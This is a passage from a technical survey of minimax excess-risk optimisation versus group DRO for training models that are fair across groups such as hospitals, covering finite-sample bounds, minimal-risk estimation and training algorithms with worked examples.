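The opposing case is that using raw risk can make one group worse off without helping another. *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018) makes this objection to raw reconstruction error in principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data to a few dimensions. It therefore measures how far each group falls short of its own best compression and minimises the largest shortfall. With two groups, the solution gives both the same average shortfall per person. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019), a paper on healthcare,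 makes the related point that if noise differs between groups, their risks can be equalised only by making predictions worse for somebody.

Pareto efficiency does not settle the dispute between the two objectives. It excludes the model with risks of (0.40, 0.40) when (0.05, 0.40) is available. But both models in the coin example are Pareto-efficient, since each is better for one group, so the requirement permits the lopsided trade that group DRO makes there. Martinez and colleagues show how much of a group's risk is open to such trades. For an unrestricted model class, they prove that the cross-entropy risk, like the squared-loss risk earlier, splits into a part that does not depend on the classifier and the excess risk, which here measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

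Under the MERO solution, no group's risk is more than p* above its minimum, so no other model in the class could lower any group's risk by more than p*. If p* is 0.01, raw-risk training can barely help the worst-off group, however high its risk. In the example above, no other linear score could lower hospital A's risk by more than 0.01. Hospital A needs a better model class. Once it has one, its minimal risk falls, its excess risk under the old model rises, and MERO gives it more weight. Until then, the danger is mostly in reporting. A hospital that publishes only excess risks hides the 0.26, so it should publish the raw and minimal risks as well.

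When p* is large, the conflict is real. Suppose the choice is between a, with risks of (0.10, 0.40), and b, with (0.30, 0.30). Choosing b over a lowers group 2's risk by 0.10 but raises group 1's by 0.20. A follower of Rawls would choose b. Someone who thinks each group is owed a result close to its own best would choose a, at least until c becomes available. The choice between them can't be settled from the risks alone.

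### Matching the objective to the use

Raw risk is the better target when the risk has to stay below a fixed ceiling. If a regulator allows a risk of at most 0.35 at any hospital, model b complies and model a does not. But MERO selects a from the class of two. Group DRO always finds a compliant model if the class contains one. MERO is certain to find one only if the ceiling is at least the highest minimal risk plus p*.

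Excess risk suits a case where hospitals choose whether to take part. A hospital with enough data to train its own model would compare the shared model's risk with R_i*, and the excess is the extra risk it accepts by sharing. Excess risk also suits losses with a large component that no model can influence, such as chance in the outcome. Anderson and Zachary give a similar reason for using regret in energy planning, where a scenario's total cost may include hydrogen infrastructure that does not affect how much generating capacity to build.

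If the minimal risks are close together, the choice between MERO and group DRO hardly matters, and group DRO doesn't require estimating them. Konti and colleagues likewise conclude that subtracting the minimal risks helps when it changes which group is worst, which requires minimal risks that differ and can be estimated reliably. If the minimal risks are far apart, it helps to check how each group's best model performs in the other groups. If a group's benchmark comes from a model like f_1, which has a risk of 1 in the other group, MERO may be comparing that group's risk with one that no shared model could come near.

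In some applications, the objective can combine average risk with the largest excess risk, as *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) does for reconstruction risk. Minimising an average of the two groups' risks plus a multiple of the largest excess selects 0.3 in the coin example, whatever the multiple. In Example 1 with ε = 0.01, it selects f_3 unless the multiple exceeds about 24. Somebody has to choose the multiple, and the score still changes whenever a new model achieves a lower risk in some group than any earlier model.

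## What a finite sample can guarantee

The comparisons so far used each model's true risks. In practice, hospitals must estimate both the risks and the minimal risks from a sample, so the model they choose may be worse than the true MERO solution. Suppose they find the model that exactly minimises the largest excess risk on the sample (the next section describes an algorithm that nearly does this). How large can that model's excess risk be on new patients from each hospital?

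### Many groups from one sample

Agarwal and Zhang assume that all n records come from a single distribution, P_0, and that each group's distribution is a reweighted version of it. An importance weight r_i(z) gives how many times more common the record z is in group i than in P_0. These weights average one under P_0, and

R_i(w) = E[r_i(z) ℓ(w; z)], with z drawn from P_0.

For the m hospitals, P_0 is the pooled population. If hospital i supplies a share p_i of it, then r_i(z) is 1/p_i for that hospital's records and zero for all others, so each record from a hospital with 1% of the records has a weight of 100. The largest weight in group i is b_i, and the largest in any group is b.

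The set-up also covers a hospital that supplied no records. If its patients differ from those in the pool only in being older, and age affects the disease there as it does elsewhere, age-dependent weights make the pooled records representative of its patients. But the learner has to know the weights, and no weight can represent patients who never occur in P_0. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) extends the excess-risk objective to targets produced by transforming the training data. These targets can include records unlike any in P_0.

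The sample version of the risk is

R̂_i(w) = (1/n) Σ r_i(z_j) ℓ(w; z_j),

where the sum runs over the n records. For a hospital, this is very nearly the average loss on its own records. The model ŵ then minimises

max over i of [R̂_i(w) − min over w′ of R̂_i(w′)].

Both terms in the brackets come from the same records.

### The bound for general losses

Agarwal and Zhang's Theorem 2 applies to any loss that stays between 0 and 1 and does not change too abruptly with the prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every group i satisfies

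R_i(ŵ) − R_i* ≤ p* + C · max over j of [√(σ_j² d/n) + b_j d/n].

The first term, p*, is the optimal worst-group excess, which would remain even with unlimited data. The rest arises because the sample is finite. C is a fixed constant, and d is a complexity term that grows with the logarithms of the number of distinguishable models in the class, the number of groups, and 1/δ. For a class with a fixed number of parameters, d is roughly that number times log n. The quantity σ_j² is the average squared importance weight under P_0.

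For hospitals, σ_j² and b_j both equal 1/p_j, so the square root becomes √(d/n_j), where n_j = n p_j is the expected number of records from hospital j. With 100,000 records and d = 10, the square root is √(10/1,000) = 0.1 for a hospital with 1% of the records and about 0.01 for one with 90%. But the bound takes the maximum over j, so the smaller hospital's value determines the guarantee for both.

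The proof requires only that R̂_i(w) lie within some ε of R_i(w) for all models and groups at once. Bernstein's inequality gives this for a single model, with an error that depends on the variance and range of the weighted loss, and a finite set of representative models extends it to the whole class. The sample minimum is then also within ε of R_i*, so each excess computed from the sample is within 2ε of the true one. The largest true excess of ŵ is therefore at most its largest sample excess plus 2ε. Since ŵ minimises the largest sample excess, its value is no higher than that of w_MERO, which is at most p* + 2ε. This bounds the largest true excess of ŵ by p* + 4ε.

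The same argument for group DRO gives a worst-group risk of at most D + 2ε, where D is again the lowest worst-group risk in the class. Estimating the minimal risks therefore doubles the sampling-error term in this argument, but does not change how it shrinks with n. A bound that depends on the logarithm of the number of groups is not useful for a neighbourhood with infinitely many distributions. Nietert and Kuhn prove separate finite-sample guarantees for such neighbourhoods in linear regression.

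### Faster rates for squared loss

For squared loss and a convex class, with outcomes and predictions between −1 and 1, Theorem 4 improves the bound to

R_i(ŵ) − R_i* ≤ p* + C[√(p* b d/n) + b d/n].

If p* is zero, the sampling error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so ten times as much data reduces it tenfold rather than about threefold.

The improvement comes from comparing two models on the same patients. Suppose a patient's outcome is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and compare the best guess, 0.3, with 0.31. The squared loss of the guess 0.3 is 0.09 when the outcome is 0 and 0.49 when it is 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.18. The difference between the two guesses' losses is 0.0061 or −0.0139, with a standard deviation of 0.009. An unlikely outcome raises both losses by nearly the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the increase.

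In general, the difference between the losses of w and w_i* (the best model for group i) equals (w − w_i*)(w + w_i* − 2y). If all predictions and outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the average of its square is at most 16 times the average squared distance between the two models' predictions. For a convex class, that squared distance is at most the excess risk, by the inequality proved earlier. A small excess risk therefore implies that the loss difference has a small variance, which makes the difference easy to estimate. If two guesses are a distance t apart, the excess is t², but the sampling error is of order t/√n. The excess is larger than the sampling error once t exceeds about 1/√n, so only an excess of order 1/n can go undetected.

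This reasoning fails when p* is positive, because every model then has positive excess risk on at least one group. In their proof, Agarwal and Zhang estimate each excess risk up to a relative error γ plus a term of order b d/(γn). Choosing γ to balance γp* against b d/(γn) produces the cross term √(p* b d/n).

Their introduction gives the improved rate as B/n, with B for the largest weight, but that is accurate only when p* is close to zero or when a constant multiple of p* is acceptable. The coin example shows that the slow term is real. Let w be any number between 0 and 1, so that p* is 0.04, and let S be the error in the coin's average over the sample. The sample solution is the midpoint 0.3 + S/2, and its largest excess is

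0.04 + 0.2|S| + S²/4.

The amount above p* is of order 1/√n, because S is. With 10,000 tosses, S is typically about 0.005, which adds around 0.001 to the largest excess. The S² term, which falls as 1/n, adds less than 0.00001.

### Does raw risk converge more slowly?

Agarwal and Zhang state in Proposition 6 that, under the conditions of Theorem 4, the gap between group DRO and its own target, D, is at least of order √(ln n / n) with probability 1 − 1/n.

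The construction has two groups of about n/2 records each. Outcomes in group i equal μ_i plus or minus 1 with equal probability, and the two means are 1 apart. A model is again a single guess, so its risk in group i is (w − μ_i)² + 1. Group DRO's true solution is the midpoint between the means, with a worst-group risk of 1.25. On the sample, the average noise S_i in group i is not exactly zero, and the empirical risk becomes (w − μ_i)² + 1 − 2S_i(w − μ_i). Setting the two empirical risks equal moves the solution away from the midpoint by

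ξ = (S_1 + S_2) / (2(1 + S_1 − S_2)),

if μ_1 is the larger mean. The worst-group risk rises by ξ² + |ξ|. The linear term appears because moving away from the midpoint brings the guess closer to one mean and takes it further from the other.

This establishes a slow rate, though a slightly weaker one than the proposition states. The proof bounds |ξ| only from above, but a lower bound on the gap requires |ξ| to be large. S_1 + S_2 is typically of order 1/√n but is sometimes close to zero by chance, so the construction supports a typical gap of order 1/√n. With 10,000 records, the worst-group risk would typically be about 0.01 above 1.25.

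The more important problem is that MERO does no better here. Both groups have a minimal risk of 1, so the two objectives have the same true solution. MERO's sample solution is the midpoint between the sample means, which misses the true midpoint by (S_1 + S_2)/2, almost the same error as group DRO's. The proposition compares an example where p* is large, at 0.25, with a fast rate that requires p* to be near zero.

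Aligned groups give a fairer comparison, and MERO can have a real advantage there. Suppose each patient's group is recorded, a model consists of two guesses, one per group, and the noise has the same true variance in both groups. The sample variances will usually differ by order 1/√n. If group 1's is higher, group DRO allows any guess for group 2 that keeps its empirical risk below group 1's, so group 2's excess risk can be of order 1/√n. MERO sets each guess to its group's sample mean, which gives an excess risk of order 1/n. Some of this advantage arises only because group DRO's solutions are tied, since the tie-breaking rule described earlier, which next minimises the second-highest risk, would also select the two sample means.

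### Scaling each group's excess

Theorem 4 gives every group the rate of the group with the largest weight. To fix this, Agarwal and Zhang propose scaled MRO (SMRO), which divides each group's empirical excess by a number c_i before taking the maximum. They set c_i to b_i for squared loss and a convex class, and to σ̂_i + b_i/√n for general losses, where σ̂_i² is the average squared weight in the sample.

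For the general case, write s* for the smallest value over w of the largest [R_j(w) − R_j*]/c_j. Theorem 7 then gives

R_i(ŵ) − R_i* ≤ c_i s* + C d[√(σ_i²/n) + b_i/n].

The sampling error now depends on group i's own weights, not on the maximum over all groups. The price is a factor of d where Theorem 2 had √d in its main term, because the scale c_i does not use d. Theorem 8 is the counterpart for squared loss and convex classes, with s* defined using b_j:

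R_i(ŵ) − R_i* ≤ b_i [s* + C(√(s* d/n) + d/n)].

If the groups are aligned, s* is zero and the excess risk in group i is at most of order b_i d/n (Corollary 9). For hospitals, this bound is d/n_i. The table compares the guarantees for squared loss and aligned groups with 100,000 records and d = 10, leaving out constants.

| Records from the hospital | b_i | MERO guarantee | SMRO guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
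| 90,000 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 9,000 | 11 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The large hospitals gain a lot and the smallest loses nothing. For comparison, when a linear regression model is correct, ordinary least squares on the unweighted records has an excess risk of about d/n on P_0, where d is the number of coefficients. If P_0 is one of the targets, SMRO's bound on its excess risk is about (d + ln m)/n, so protecting the other m − 1 targets adds only about (ln m)/n. MERO's bound is b times larger than SMRO's.

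All this depends on alignment. In general, SMRO does not keep the worst-case guarantees of the unscaled method, although Agarwal and Zhang write that it does, because dividing by c_i changes the target. Suppose that in the coin example 90% of the records come from group 1 and 10% from the coin. SMRO minimises the larger of (w − 0.1)²/1.11 and (w − 0.5)²/10, which gives w = 0.2 even with unlimited data. The excess risks are then 0.01 and 0.09, compared with 0.04 for both groups under MERO. The small group has nine times the excess risk of the large one only because it supplied fewer records. This is a poor result for a method meant to protect the worst-off group, so scaling makes sense mainly when we have reason to believe that one model suits every group.

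### Separate samples and unseen groups

Hospitals usually know how many records each of them has, so a separate sample from each is often the more natural assumption. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, prove bounds for this case, and the constants are explicit. Let r be the largest sampling error in any group, typically of order √((d + ln m)/n_min), where n_min is the size of the smallest sample. The worst-group excess is then above p* by at most

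4r in general, and 4√(3p*) r + (4 + 2√6) r² under a fast-rate condition.

The condition holds when the variance of the loss difference is at most a constant times the excess risk, as it is for squared loss and many other strongly convex losses. As in Theorem 4, the 1/n rate appears only if p* is zero. The constants also make such guarantees loose. With r = 0.1 and p* = 0.04, the general bound allows 0.40 above p*, and the faster one still allows 0.23.

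Mo and colleagues also treat the observed groups as a random sample from a larger population of groups and bound the worst excess over that whole population. This adds an error that depends on the number of groups m and on how rare the worst cases are. If the chance that a random group comes within a small distance t of the worst possible excess is about t^α, the added error is roughly m^(−1/α), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 hospitals, the added error is roughly 0.01 for α = 1 and 0.32 for α = 4, and collecting more records from the same hospitals does not reduce it.

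### The cost of noisy labels

Classification is harder than the squared-loss results suggest, even for aligned groups. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study m groups that share one best classifier, whose probability of error on every kind of patient stays below one half by a fixed margin. (PAC learning is the standard theory of learning from one distribution.) Let d now stand for the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns of labels a class of classifiers can produce. For a single group, reaching an excess error of ε takes about d/ε records. Without label noise, m groups together need only about (d + m)/ε records, so each extra group adds only about 1/ε.

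Constant noise removes this economy. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that every method needs at least about

d/ε + m · min(1/ε², d/ε)

records in total, even if it may give each group its own classifier. The argument is that a method which can learn a good classifier for every group can also test whether a given classifier is good, and testing is expensive. Telling an error of 0.25 from one of 0.25 + ε takes about 1/ε² records. Comparing the classifier with a near-best one on the same patients takes only about 1/ε, since differences vary less, but finding the near-best one costs d/ε. In the hard cases, at most one group has patients on whom the classifier does worse than it should, and nobody knows which group it is, so every group needs its own test.

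For 50 groups with d = 100 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 22,000 records, well below the 100,000 needed to train separately. At ε = 0.001 it gives 5.1 million, compared with 5 million for separate training, so sharing data saves nothing. Theorem 4's rate for m equal groups would also require about m d/ε records, as many as separate training. Theorem 4 concerns squared loss, so the two results do not conflict, but the lower bound makes it unlikely that a better analysis could achieve high precision in classification with far fewer records.

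Minimising excess risk requires even more records when the minimal risks are unknown. Hanashiro and colleagues show that matching each group's own unknown minimum adds at least about m√d/ε records. Matching the highest minimal risk, which is the group DRO target here, does not require these extra records. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the requirement per group rises from about 400 records to at least 2,000.

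These are worst-case results, and particular problems can be easier. Hanashiro and Jaillet (2023), in *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning*, derive guarantees that depend on how much worse the inferior models are than the best one and improve faster as the sample grows. In the two-model version of the coin example, for instance, the chance of picking the wrong model falls exponentially with n under either objective.

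### Predictors outside the model class

The term p* arises because a single model from the class has to be used for everybody. Multi-group learning drops this restriction. It defines groups by recorded features, such as patients over 70 or patients of one clinic, and the predictor may combine several models according to the groups a patient belongs to. If the groups do not overlap, it can use each group's best model. Overlapping groups are harder to handle because the best model for patients over 70 and the best model for the clinic may disagree about a patient in both groups.

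*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that Tosh and Hsu introduced in 2022. The method pairs every model with every group, and each pair predicts only for that group's patients. It goes through the records in order, moving weight towards the pairs with lower losses, and then averages the weights. The final predictor uses these averaged weights to choose a model at random. Its excess risk on each group is of order 1/√n_g, where n_g is the expected number of records in the group. Each group's rate is therefore set by its own size, as with SMRO, but without alignment or a p* term.

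The rate improves to 1/n_g for any group where, for every mixture the method might use, the average squared difference in loss from the group's best model is at most a constant times the average difference. This is the same kind of variance inequality as in Theorem 4. The method can be run without knowing which groups satisfy it. One sufficient condition is that the group's best model beats every other by a fixed margin among patients who belong to the same set of groups. A margin on the group as a whole is not enough. Sun and colleagues construct problems with such margins in which every learner still has an error of order 1/√n on some group.

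Without conditions of this kind, the slow rate is unavoidable. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, proves that about (d_G + d_H)/ε² records are sufficient, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and the models. Under mild conditions on the classes, that many are also necessary, however much computation is available. The requirement falls to order 1/ε if every group has a model that makes no errors on it and each patient belongs to only a few groups.

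Here ε bounds each group's excess multiplied by the group's share of the population. To bound the excess by ε within a group that makes up 1% of patients, the general algorithm must be run with 0.01ε in place of ε, which requires 10,000 times as many records. When each patient belongs to only a few groups and the learner can list them, Okoroafor reduces that factor to 100, which is what training on the small group alone would require.

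## Estimating the lowest achievable risk of each group

To train a model with the MERO objective, the hospitals need an algorithm, and that algorithm has to cope with minimal risks that nobody knows. With group weights q, the problem is

min over w in W of max over q in Δ_m of φ(w, q), where φ(w, q) = Σ q_i [R_i(w) − R_i*].

If the risks are convex, this is the same kind of saddle-point problem as group DRO, and the same methods would solve it if the R_i* were known. The gradient in w is also the same. But the gradient in q is the vector of excess risks, R_1(w) − R_1* to R_m(w) − R_m*, so updating the weights q requires an estimate of each R_i*. We call such an estimate a reference.

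An algorithm returns a pair (w, q), and its optimisation error is

max over q′ of φ(w, q′) − min over w′ of φ(w′, q).

The left-hand term is the worst-group excess of w. The right-hand term is at most p*, because the MERO solution's weighted excess is at most p* under any weights. The worst-group excess of w is therefore at most p* plus the optimisation error.

### Refitting the model in every round

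Agarwal and Zhang solve the sample version of the problem as a repeated game. They begin by fitting a separate model to each group and recording its lowest average loss, R̂_i^min, which serves as the reference. The weights start out equal. In round t, the learner picks the model w_t that minimises Σ q_i R̂_i(w) under the current weights, and the adversary then updates each weight to

q_i · exp(η [R̂_i(w_t) − R̂_i^min]),

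and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Groups with a large excess gain weight, so the next fit pays more attention to them. With two equally weighted groups, excesses of 0.2 and 0, and η = 1, the weights become 0.55 and 0.45.

The guarantee follows from two facts. Since w_t is the best fit for the current weights, its weighted excess is at most p̂, the smallest worst-group excess that any single model reaches on the sample. The exponential update is also a low-regret method in the online-learning sense. Over T rounds, the total weighted excess falls short of the total for any one group by at most 2b√(T ln m), where b is again the largest importance weight and η is √(ln m/(b²T)). Combining the two and dividing by T shows that the excess of every group, averaged over the models w_1 to w_T, is at most

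p̂ + 2b√(ln m / T).

The bound applies to an average over the models from all T rounds, so a model drawn at random from those rounds has an expected excess below this level in each group. Agarwal and Zhang's Proposition 12 is stronger, because it bounds the average of each model's largest excess across the groups. As printed, it also leaves out p̂. The coin example shows why the stronger result fails. If only the models 0.3 and 0.6 are available, the learner plays 0.3 when group 1 has more than an eighth of the weight and 0.6 when group 1 has less. In the long run, the learner plays 0.6 in one round out of eight. The average excess is then 0.026 in both groups, slightly below the 0.03 that the best single model achieves. But the largest excess of a randomly drawn model is 0.03 seven times out of eight and 0.21 otherwise, which averages 0.053.

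If the loss is convex in the prediction, we can average the predictions of all T models instead of drawing one model at random. In the example, the average prediction is 0.3375, which has an excess risk of 0.016 in both groups but is not in the two-model class.

A related claim, Proposition 11, is that the MERO solution is always the best fit for some fixed weighting of the groups. This is true for convex problems but not in Agarwal and Zhang's own Example 1. MERO selects f_2 in that example, but no weighting makes f_2 the best fit, so f_2 is never played in the game. The game alternates between f_1 and f_3 instead, with an average excess risk of about 0.27 in each group.

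The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Agarwal and Zhang suggest T = n² rounds, which makes the optimisation error of order 1/n, no larger than the sampling error at its fastest rate. Each round fits a model to all n records, so 10,000 records would require 100 million fits. For general losses, the sampling error is of order 1/√n, so a number of rounds proportional to n is enough. That still means thousands of fits, and for a neural network each fit is a full training run. The fits do not have to be exact, provided their error is comparable to the sampling error.

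### Small steps on fresh records

Zhang and colleagues replace the fits with stochastic mirror descent, a gradient method that takes a small step after each random sample and measures the step by a distance suited to the domain. The group weights get the same exponential update as in the game, and the model's update can be an ordinary gradient step. Each sample is new, so the method works directly on the true risks and there is no separate sampling error to add.

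Their multi-stage method has three parts:

1. For each group, run T steps of mirror descent on that group's risk alone, using one record per step. The average of the iterates is the group's own model, w̄_i.
2. Draw T fresh records from each group and use the average loss of w̄_i on them as the reference.
3. Solve the saddle-point problem with the references held fixed, again for T steps, drawing one record from every group at each step.

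Each part uses mT records, for a total of 3mT. If the risks and the domain are convex, the domain and the gradients are bounded, and the losses lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability each part contributes an error of order √(log m / T), and the total error of the method is of the same order.

To reduce the error to ε, T must be of order (log m)/ε². With 10 hospitals (m = 10) and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, T is about 23,000 and the method uses roughly 690,000 records. The game needs a similar number of rounds to reach the same optimisation error, but each round goes through the whole dataset, whereas a mirror-descent step in the last stage uses only 10 records.

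Any method for group DRO needs at least about m/ε² records in the worst case. Not knowing the minimal risks therefore multiplies the number of records needed by at most a constant times log m in this setting. The classification results of Hanashiro and colleagues were less favourable, because the number of extra records grew with the complexity of the class. The result here relies instead on convexity and on bounds on the domain and gradients.

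Zhang and colleagues point out that the middle stage is optional, because the last stage can subtract the loss of w̄_i on the same patient on whom it evaluates w. On average the difference is R_i(w) − R_i(w̄_i), so the reference is in effect the true risk of w̄_i, which no longer has to be estimated. This saves mT records. It also reduces the noise, for the same reason as in the argument for fast rates. However, the last stage then has to store m models instead of m numbers, and evaluate one of them on every record.

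The user still has to choose T in advance, and no shared model exists until the last stage begins. Updating the references during training removes both drawbacks.

### Only differences between the errors matter

Write R̃_i for the reference of group i and δ_i = R̃_i − R_i* for its error. An algorithm that uses the references solves the problem for

φ̃(w, q) = Σ q_i [R_i(w) − R̃_i],

which differs from φ by Σ q_i δ_i. Lemma 1 of Zhang and colleagues bounds the damage when each reference is the true risk of a trained model. For any pair (w, q),

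optimisation error for φ ≤ optimisation error for φ̃ + 2 max over i of δ_i.

So if every group's own model is within 0.01 of its minimal risk, the references add at most 0.02.

The proof is short and gives a sharper result. Replacing φ̃ with φ raises the maximum over q by at most the largest δ_i. It changes the minimum over w by exactly Σ q_i δ_i, which is at least the smallest δ_i. The optimisation error therefore grows by at most the spread, max δ_i − min δ_i. In Lemma 1, no δ_i is negative because the risk of a trained model is never below R_i*. The spread is then at most the largest δ_i, so the factor of 2 is unnecessary.

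Konti and colleagues make the spread the subject of their Proposition 4. If every reference is 0.1 too high, every excess appears 0.1 too low and the ranking of models stays the same. In general, a model trained with the references satisfies

max over i of [R_i(w) − R_i*] ≤ p* + (max δ_i − min δ_i) + the solver's own error.

Group DRO is the special case in which all the references are equal. Setting them to zero gives δ_i = −R_i*, and the bound becomes the earlier one for w_DRO, with the spread of the minimal risks added to p*. References that understate the differences between the minimal risks therefore move MERO towards group DRO, and MERO can do worse than group DRO if the references introduce false differences.

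In the two-model coin example, the risks are (0.04, 0.29) for the model 0.3 and (0.25, 0.26) for 0.6, and the correct references are 0.04 and 0.26. Suppose group 2's reference is too low by δ. The apparent excesses become (0, 0.03 + δ) and (0.21, δ), so the choice flips from 0.3 to 0.6 once δ is greater than 0.18. Setting group 1's reference too high by more than 0.18 has the same effect. With equal references, the error in their difference is 0.22, which is why group DRO selects 0.6. Errors smaller than 0.18 don't change the choice here, because there are only two models.

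With a richer class, errors of any size change the solution. If w can be any number between 0 and 1, the solution for a small δ is 0.3 + 1.25δ. With δ = 0.02, the solution is 0.325 and group 2's weight rises from 0.50 to about 0.56. The worst-group excess rises from 0.040 to 0.051, about half the increase the bound allows.

### Estimates that are too high or too low

A reference estimated from data usually errs in a predictable direction. The held-out risk of a trained model is too high on average. On fresh records its expected value is the model's true risk, which cannot be lower than R_i*. The lowest average loss on the training records is too low on average, because the minimum is taken after the luck of the sample is known:

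E[min over w of R̂_i(w)] ≤ min over w of E[R̂_i(w)] = R_i*.

Suppose a hospital estimates a mean from n patients' outcomes with variance 1, under squared loss. The minimal risk is 1. The sample mean has an average loss of 1 − 1/n on its training data and 1 + 1/n on new patients. Using these losses to estimate the minimal risk gives 0.9 and 1.1 on average for a hospital with 10 patients, and 0.999 and 1.001 for one with 1,000.

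The error in estimating a group's lowest achievable risk depends on the group's size, so it does not cancel when groups are compared. Held-out estimates are too high mainly for small groups, so they understate those groups' excess risk and reduce their weight. Training-set estimates tend to be too low for small groups, which overstates their excess risk and increases their weight. Both errors grow with the noise and the number of parameters.

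Training-set references have an advantage when the shared model's loss is computed on the same records. In the example above, R̂_i(w) − R̂_i^min is the squared distance from w to the sample mean, because the sample variance appears in both terms and cancels. If the reference comes from other records, the difference between the two sample variances remains, and it is typically of order 1/√n. Using the same records therefore gives a better comparison for a simple class, and Agarwal and Zhang rely on this for their fast rates.

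Training loss is a poor estimate of a group's lowest achievable risk when the model class is flexible. A large neural network can often bring every group's training loss close to zero. The estimates are then nearly equal, so MERO on the training data effectively becomes group DRO, however much the true minimal risks differ. In that case, the minimal risks have to be estimated on held-out data.

### Nested cross-validation

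Konti and colleagues estimate each group's reference on held-out patients and allow for uncertainty about which architecture suits the group. Their Algorithm 1 splits the group's training patients into five folds and holds out each in turn. It compares 14 candidate predictors on the other four folds using an inner three-fold cross-validation, trains the best one on all four, and scores it on the held-out patients. The raw estimate is the average of the held-out losses.

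The candidates range from a constant predictor, which ignores the features, to the architecture of the final shared model. Linear models and small networks fall between these, each trained on either the group's patients or all patients, with or without extra weight on rare classes. Testing all the candidates takes up to 215 training runs per group, which is practical for small models on tables of medical records but hardly practical for large models.

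The inner cross-validation is needed because choosing the best of 14 candidates and scoring it on the same patients would reintroduce the downward bias of taking a minimum. Proposition 3 shows that when the scored fold is kept out of the selection, the raw estimate is on average no lower than the best risk any candidate could reach. The estimate can still be below R_i*, because some candidates have architectures that the shared model cannot represent and may reach a lower risk. The proposition also does not show how large the error is.

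Konti and colleagues then subtract a margin from the raw estimate, because they consider a reference that is too high more harmful than one that is too low, as it would hide part of a group's excess risk. The margin is half the width of a bootstrap confidence interval, obtained by resampling the held-out losses 4,000 times and averaging each resample. They treat it as a rule of thumb, not a true confidence bound, and they do not let the reference fall below zero. They also cap the raw estimate at the held-out loss of the constant predictor, since a class that contains constant predictors cannot have a minimal risk above that of the best one.

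The margin fits poorly with their Proposition 4. Giving every group the same margin would change nothing, so the correction has an effect only when the margins differ. Those differences depend mostly on the number of patients in each group and how much their losses vary. The estimates for Fed-Heart, a dataset of 920 patients from four cardiology hospitals, show how large the differences can be.

| Hospital | Raw estimate | Margin | Reference |
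|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 0.466 | 0.084 | 0.382 |
| Hungarian | 0.486 | 0.110 | 0.376 |
| Switzerland | 0.238 | 0.163 | 0.076 |
| VA | 0.567 | 0.146 | 0.421 |

The margin removes two thirds of the estimate for Switzerland, which has only 123 patients. Even if all the raw estimates were exact, the margins would make Switzerland's excess risk look 0.079 larger relative to Cleveland's. When Konti and colleagues gave each hospital a separate set of features, Switzerland's reference fell from 0.237 to 0.027, while Cleveland's fell by 0.054. They call the references of the smallest hospitals unreliable. Extra weight for small groups may be desirable in itself, but here it comes from uncertainty about their references, with no evidence that the shared model serves those patients badly.

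The margins are much smaller in a sample of 17,005 adults from NHANES, a health survey, where they range from 0.014 to 0.031 across the three groups. But the references range only from 0.242 to 0.279, so the correction is still not negligible compared with the differences between groups that it is meant to preserve.

For EMBED, a large mammography dataset, Konti and colleagues used a procedure that needs less computation. For each group, they cross-validated one model trained on that group alone and one trained on all groups, and used the smaller of the two losses as the reference, without a margin. Proposition 3 does not cover this procedure because it again takes a minimum over estimates from the same patients. They warn that the references may be too low for the smallest groups.

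### Replacing the reference with a correction

For squared loss, it is possible to aim at the MERO target without computing any references. Hastings and colleagues let the adversary choose a group i and also a function g of the features, and minimise over w the largest value of

E_i[2(y − w(x)) g(x) − g(x)²].

They call this the adversarial moment objective. The term (y − w(x)) g(x) measures whether the model's errors are correlated with g. If they are, w makes systematic errors that could be predicted from the features. The term g(x)² stops the adversary from inflating the value by scaling g up.

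The link to excess risk is a matter of completing the square. For every patient,

2(y − w(x)) g(x) − g(x)² = (y − w(x))² − (y − w(x) − g(x))².

The right-hand side is how much the squared error falls when g(x) is added to the prediction. The adversary therefore looks for the correction g that reduces the error most. If the allowed corrections are exactly those that turn w into another model in the class, the largest reduction in group i is R_i(w) − R_i*.

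In the coin example with w = 0.6 and constant corrections, the errors average −0.1, so the best correction is −0.1 and the objective is 2 × 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.01. This equals the excess risk of w = 0.6 when w can be any number between 0 and 1, and it does not include the coin's variance of 0.25.

The method must still find each group's best model, because the adversary's best correction leads to that model. But the learner and the adversary improve together, with no separate fitting stage beforehand. For a general convex class, the method needs m adversaries in every round, so it takes no less computation than the game.

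The objective also depends on the choice of corrections. For linear scores with unrestricted coefficients, the difference between two models is another linear score, so the objective equals the excess risk exactly. In other classes, the differences between models can include corrections that take w outside the class. The adversary then compares w with a predictor better than any in the class, and the objective can exceed the excess risk. Even then, Hastings and colleagues prove that if every group has some model in the class within squared distance ε of its best predictor, the solution's largest squared distance from the best predictors is at most ε above the smallest value possible. Their guarantee for finite samples is much looser. For linear models with a penalty on large coefficients, it allows 16 times that smallest value plus 20ε, in addition to the sampling error, whereas Agarwal and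 Zhang's bounds have p* itself as the leading term.

The computation is also simple for linear models. Without the penalties, the adversary's best correction is the least-squares fit to the model's current errors, and a group's objective is the average square of that fit. This objective can be computed directly from a formula, without training an adversary. Each round then needs one matrix inversion for the learner and some matrix multiplications for each group.

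In tests on synthetic data with up to 50 groups, Hastings and colleagues found that the method's running time stayed close to that of group DRO, while MERO's grew faster with the number of groups. However, they used plain implementations of group DRO and MERO, and they expect the same matrix shortcuts to speed up both.

The neural network version of the method trains a single adversary network that takes the group as an extra input, instead of m separate networks. It was tested on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with four groups defined by hair colour and sex. The accuracy columns give the largest shortfall of any group, in percentage points, on the original data and on a version with added noise.

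| Method | Running time | Shortfall, original | Shortfall, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 4 h 49 min | 10.0 | 28.9 |
| MERO | 12 h 30 min | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Moment objective | 7 h 28 min | 13.3 | 10.0 |

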